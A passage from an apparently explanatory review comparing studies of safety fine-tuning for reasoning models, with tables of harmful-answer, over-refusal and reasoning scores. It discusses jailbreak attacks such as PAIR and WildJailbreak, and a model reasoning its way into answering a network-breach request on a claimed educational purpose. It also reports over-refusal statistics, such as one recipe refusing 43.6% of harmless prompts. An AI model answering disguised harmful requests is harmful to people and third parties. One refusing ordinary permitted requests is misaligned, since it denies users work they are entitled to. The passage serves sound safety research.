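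- Improved: R1 must also refuse immediately, without considering other ways to fulfil the request, even if it is fictional.
- Short: GPT-4o reasons briefly about the possible harm before it refuses.
- Template: GPT-4o checks the request against eight categories of unsafe content, such as violence and privacy.
- No reasoning: an empty thinking block comes before the same one-sentence refusal every time.

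For each dataset, they used a safety classifier to remove unsafe responses, sampled 1,000 of the rest, and added 100 harmless XSTest questions with answers from R1. They then fine-tuned four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They tested the models on 50 AdvBench requests in three versions: the plain request, a version with persuasive arguments, and PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the prompt based on the target's answers. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses.

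The table shows averages across the four models. The harmful rate is also averaged across the three versions of the test. The paper gives no unit for length, but it is probably tokens in the whole response, since an empty block followed by an eight-word refusal has a length of 17.

| Safety examples | Average length | Harmful answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Reasoning accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
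| No safety training | – | 58.8 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
| Default | 566 | 40.8 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| RealSafe | 435 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 65.1 |
| Improved | 397 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 62.7 |
| Short | 155 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 63.7 |
| Template | 176 | 4.2 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| No reasoning | 17 | 31.5 | 4.8 | 56.0 |

The Improved, Short and Template examples gave nearly the same harmful rates, too close for this test to rank them. A 6% rate for one model has a standard error of about 2 points, and probably more because the three versions share the same 50 requests. Even the longest of these examples are only about an eighth as long as an average s1 trace, so the experiment provides little evidence about safety traces of several thousand tokens.

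Safety examples without reasoning produced widely varying results. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers 63.3% of the time both before and after training, while its over-refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 10.0%. Qwen3-14B's rate of harmful answers fell from 60.0% to 1.3%, the lowest for that model, but its score on a coding test dropped from 63.9% to 25.9%. In DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 92.2% to 52.2%.

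One explanation is that the no-reasoning examples teach a model to refuse only by skipping its trace. The researchers observed that the trained models leave the thinking block empty when they recognise harm, but may write a trace and then a harmful answer when they don't. The examples don't show a model how to refuse once it has started thinking about a harmful request.

### Hesitation matters more than length

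The Default examples worked poorly even though all of them had passed the safety filter. The researchers attribute this to a pattern they call weak vacillation, in which the model's trace rejects the harmful core of a request but considers going along with its framing. For example, when asked for bomb instructions in a detective story, the model reasons that it should write the scene without the instructions. Filtering doubled the share of Default examples with this pattern, from 33% to 66%, because it removed other kinds of bad reasoning but not this one.

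To test the explanation, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of 250 examples. Removing all the risky patterns except weak vacillation didn't lower the rate of harmful answers. Removing weak vacillation as well lowered it from 45.0% to 21.0%. Traces without hesitation are probably shorter, so this test doesn't hold length constant. But the main results also suggest that the content of the traces matters more than their length. From Default to RealSafe, length fell by less than a quarter, while harmful answers fell by almost three quarters. From Improved to Short, length fell by more than half, but harmful answers barely changed.

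That last comparison also changes which model wrote the examples, since R1 wrote the Improved ones and GPT-4o the Short ones. With Short examples, the 7-billion-parameter model's harmful rate was 7.3% when GPT-4o wrote them and 14.7% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. With Improved examples, it was 6.7% when R1 wrote them and 14.7% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Differences that large could easily hide a modest effect of length.

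The researchers also suggest that brief reasoning leaves an attacker less room for manipulation, but the results offer little support for this. Under PAIR, the strongest attack, the four models gave harmful answers 13.5% of the time on average after training on Short examples and 13.0% after training on Improved ones. The average was lower after training on Template examples, at 7.0%, but a checklist can fail too. In one response in the paper, a model checks a request about breaching a company's network against the categories, accepts the user's claim that it is for education, and answers. This closely resembles self-jailbreaking, although here the excuse came from the user.

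### One fixed sentence or a long trace?

*Safety Tax* compares two datasets whose traces differ more sharply. Every example in its DirectRefusal dataset has the trace "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain's traces run to several paragraphs and discuss the particular request. The researchers trained three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on 1,000 examples of each kind for five passes. All three came from the same Qwen instruct model, which gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the test requests and scored 40.40% on GPQA.

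| Model | Harmful, before (%) | Harmful, DirectRefusal (%) | Harmful, SafeChain (%) | GPQA, before (%) | GPQA, DirectRefusal (%) | GPQA, SafeChain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 | 58.59 | 35.35 | 51.52 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 |
| LIMO-32B | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it also erased all the models' GPQA gains from reasoning training. Averaged over three reasoning tests, s1.1-32B's score fell from 63.40% to 56.31% with SafeChain and to 32.49% with DirectRefusal, below the instruct model's 40.76%.

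Short traces restored more refusals and long ones preserved more reasoning, but length may not explain this because the two datasets differ in much more than length. DirectRefusal repeats one sentence with no analysis, which a model could learn to write without considering the request. Its harmful questions also come from BeaverTails, the source of the test requests, which gave it an advantage that SafeChain lacked.

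The training recipe probably made the loss of reasoning worse. The researchers included no harmless examples, so a model trained on DirectRefusal saw only one kind of trace for five passes over the data. Their learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, was 5 × 10⁻⁵. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* found that a rate ten times lower worked best for its 7-billion-parameter model, and that higher rates reduced both safety and reasoning. At that lower rate, its Short examples reduced accuracy only slightly, so short traces don't necessarily cause a large loss.

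### Fifty safety examples among a thousand long traces

Both of these studies repair a finished reasoning model. Yong and Bach instead added safety examples to the original training data of s1.1-7B and retrained the model. They used random samples of different sizes from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples whose traces apply AI companies' usage policies to a request.

With only 50 safety examples, the harmful compliance rate on StrongReject fell from 80.2% to 4.9%. The retrained model, SAFE-S1.1-7B, kept its accuracy on GPQA and MATH500. The same recipe reduced the rate from 81.7% to 8.1% in a Llama model.

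The training set still included the thousand long traces. Only 50 of its 1,050 examples were safety examples, so even if their traces had been empty, the average trace length would have fallen by less than 5%. In the notation R(L, B), *L* hardly changed and *B* stayed at 500 tokens, yet the share of safe answers rose from about 20% to 95%. A developer therefore doesn't need to shorten the long traces to get most refusals back.

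The result doesn't show that long traces were harmless, because safety examples could compensate for damage from length as well as from any other part of the fine-tuning. Testing this would require adding the same 50 examples to short maths traces and checking whether the model refused more.

The repair also worked less well against disguised requests. SAFE-S1.1-7B gave harmful answers to 19.7% of the WildJailbreak prompts, down from 90.7%. More data of the same kind didn't help much: the Llama model gave harmful answers to 24.6% of the prompts with 50 examples and 21.4% with the full STAR-1 dataset. SafeChain did worse, at 47.0%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety examples need to include adversarial prompts as well as plain harmful requests.

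### Traces that the model writes itself

Safety examples usually come from another model, so training on them can change a model's style as well as its refusals. *ThinkSafe* has each model write its own. Before each harmful prompt, the researchers add an instruction telling the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes a trace and an answer, and the researchers use Llama Guard 3 to discard unsafe responses. For harmless prompts, the model answers without the instruction. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the original prompts and these responses, so it learns to refuse without being told to.

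They compared this method with the other datasets, using LoRA throughout. The table gives the results for two models, with reasoning measured as average accuracy on four tests.

| Model | Safety examples | Harmful, StrongReject (%) | Harmful, WildJailbreak (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 63.58 | 53.15 | 1.20 | 69.18 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DirectRefusal | 33.55 | 50.20 | 43.60 | 67.64 |
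| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SafeChain | 54.63 | 45.85 | 0.40 | 69.30 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | 47.92 | 48.75 | 2.40 | 68.19 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Self-written | 41.85 | 35.40 | 0.40 | 69.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 4.47 | 38.35 | 0.40 | 76.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | DirectRefusal | 1.92 | 28.05 | 37.60 | 77.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | SafeChain | 38.95 | 36.42 | 1.20 | 78.68 |
| Qwen3-8B | STAR-1 | 1.28 | 29.25 | 6.80 | 78.59 |
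| Qwen3-8B | Self-written | 0.32 | 7.35 | 1.20 | 78.42 |

DirectRefusal damaged reasoning far less here than in *Safety Tax*, but its refusals were poorly targeted. In the DeepSeek model, it nearly halved harmful answers to plain requests while hardly changing the number for disguised ones, and it made the model refuse 43.60% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Training on the fixed sentence seems to have made the model react to alarming wording.

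SafeChain had the opposite problem. Although its examples are supposed to teach safety, Qwen3-8B gave almost nine times as many harmful answers on StrongReject after training on them. *Safety Tax* prints a SafeChain trace about a request for secret FBI information, which ends in a refusal but first includes speculation about whether the user is "just curious". One possible reason for the increase is that the model learned to look for innocent motives like this without also learning to refuse.

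Self-written traces worked best on most of the tests with harmful prompts while preserving reasoning, though not in every model. In DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama model, STAR-1 reduced harmful answers on StrongReject to 3.51%, compared with 26.52% for self-written traces. STAR-1 also lowered the average reasoning score by about 3 points, while self-written traces barely changed it.

The paper explains the advantage by the KL divergence between the training data and the model's own responses. For a given prompt, let *p* be the model's own distribution of responses, α the share of them that pass the safety filter, and *p*⁺ the distribution of those that pass. For any training data *r* that contains only passing responses,

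$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

The first term doesn't depend on who writes the training data, and is about 1.6 if 20% of the model's responses pass. The second term is zero when the training responses are the model's own passing responses, and positive when they come from another author who tends to write different ones. The refusal instruction also changes which responses are likely, so the second term isn't exactly zero for ThinkSafe's harmful prompts.

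Length matters because divergence accumulates over the tokens of a response. With the same mismatch per token, a long trace from another model pulls the student further from its own style than a short one. That would be a reason to prefer short traces when a developer has to use another model's. But this is only a tendency, and the paper cautions that divergence alone doesn't determine how well a model performs afterwards.

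The researchers also removed the traces from the self-written refusals and left the rest of the training data alone. This is a cleaner test than the no-reasoning condition above, because the refusals' author and the prompts stay the same. Their combined safety score averages three harmful-response rates with the over-refusal rate, so lower is better. Removing the traces raised the score from 29.5% to 44.4% in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, slightly worse than the 43.7% it had before any safety training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. Qwen3-0.6B's score instead improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0%, but the model lost 2 points of reasoning accuracy.

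So most models benefit from safety examples that include some reasoning before the refusal. But this test only compares a full trace with no trace, so it can't show whether half the trace would have worked as well.

### The cost in harmless requests

The amount of over-refusal that safety training causes depends heavily on the recipe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* measured an over-refusal rate of 34.0% on XSTest for the published STAR-1 version of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 0.8% for the original model. In *ThinkSafe*, STAR-1 training raised the same model's rate only from 1.2% to 2.4%.

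The LoRA training in *ThinkSafe* probably accounts for much of this gap, since it also left the model answering nearly half of the StrongReject requests. Lighter safety training produces fewer refusals of every kind. The two papers also used different numbers of XSTest prompts and may have detected refusals differently.

Shorter traces didn't consistently raise or lower over-refusal. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the over-refusal rate was 12.0% after training on Short examples and 6.7% after training on Improved ones. But in the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 2.7% for Short and 7.3% for Improved.

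The 100 harmless examples had a much clearer effect. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers only 1.3% to 2.0% of the time, but it refused up to 54.7% of the harmless test questions. Including them raised the harmful rate to between 4.0% and 7.3% but kept over-refusal at 12.0% or below. Both the examples and the harmless test questions came from XSTest, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harmless requests.
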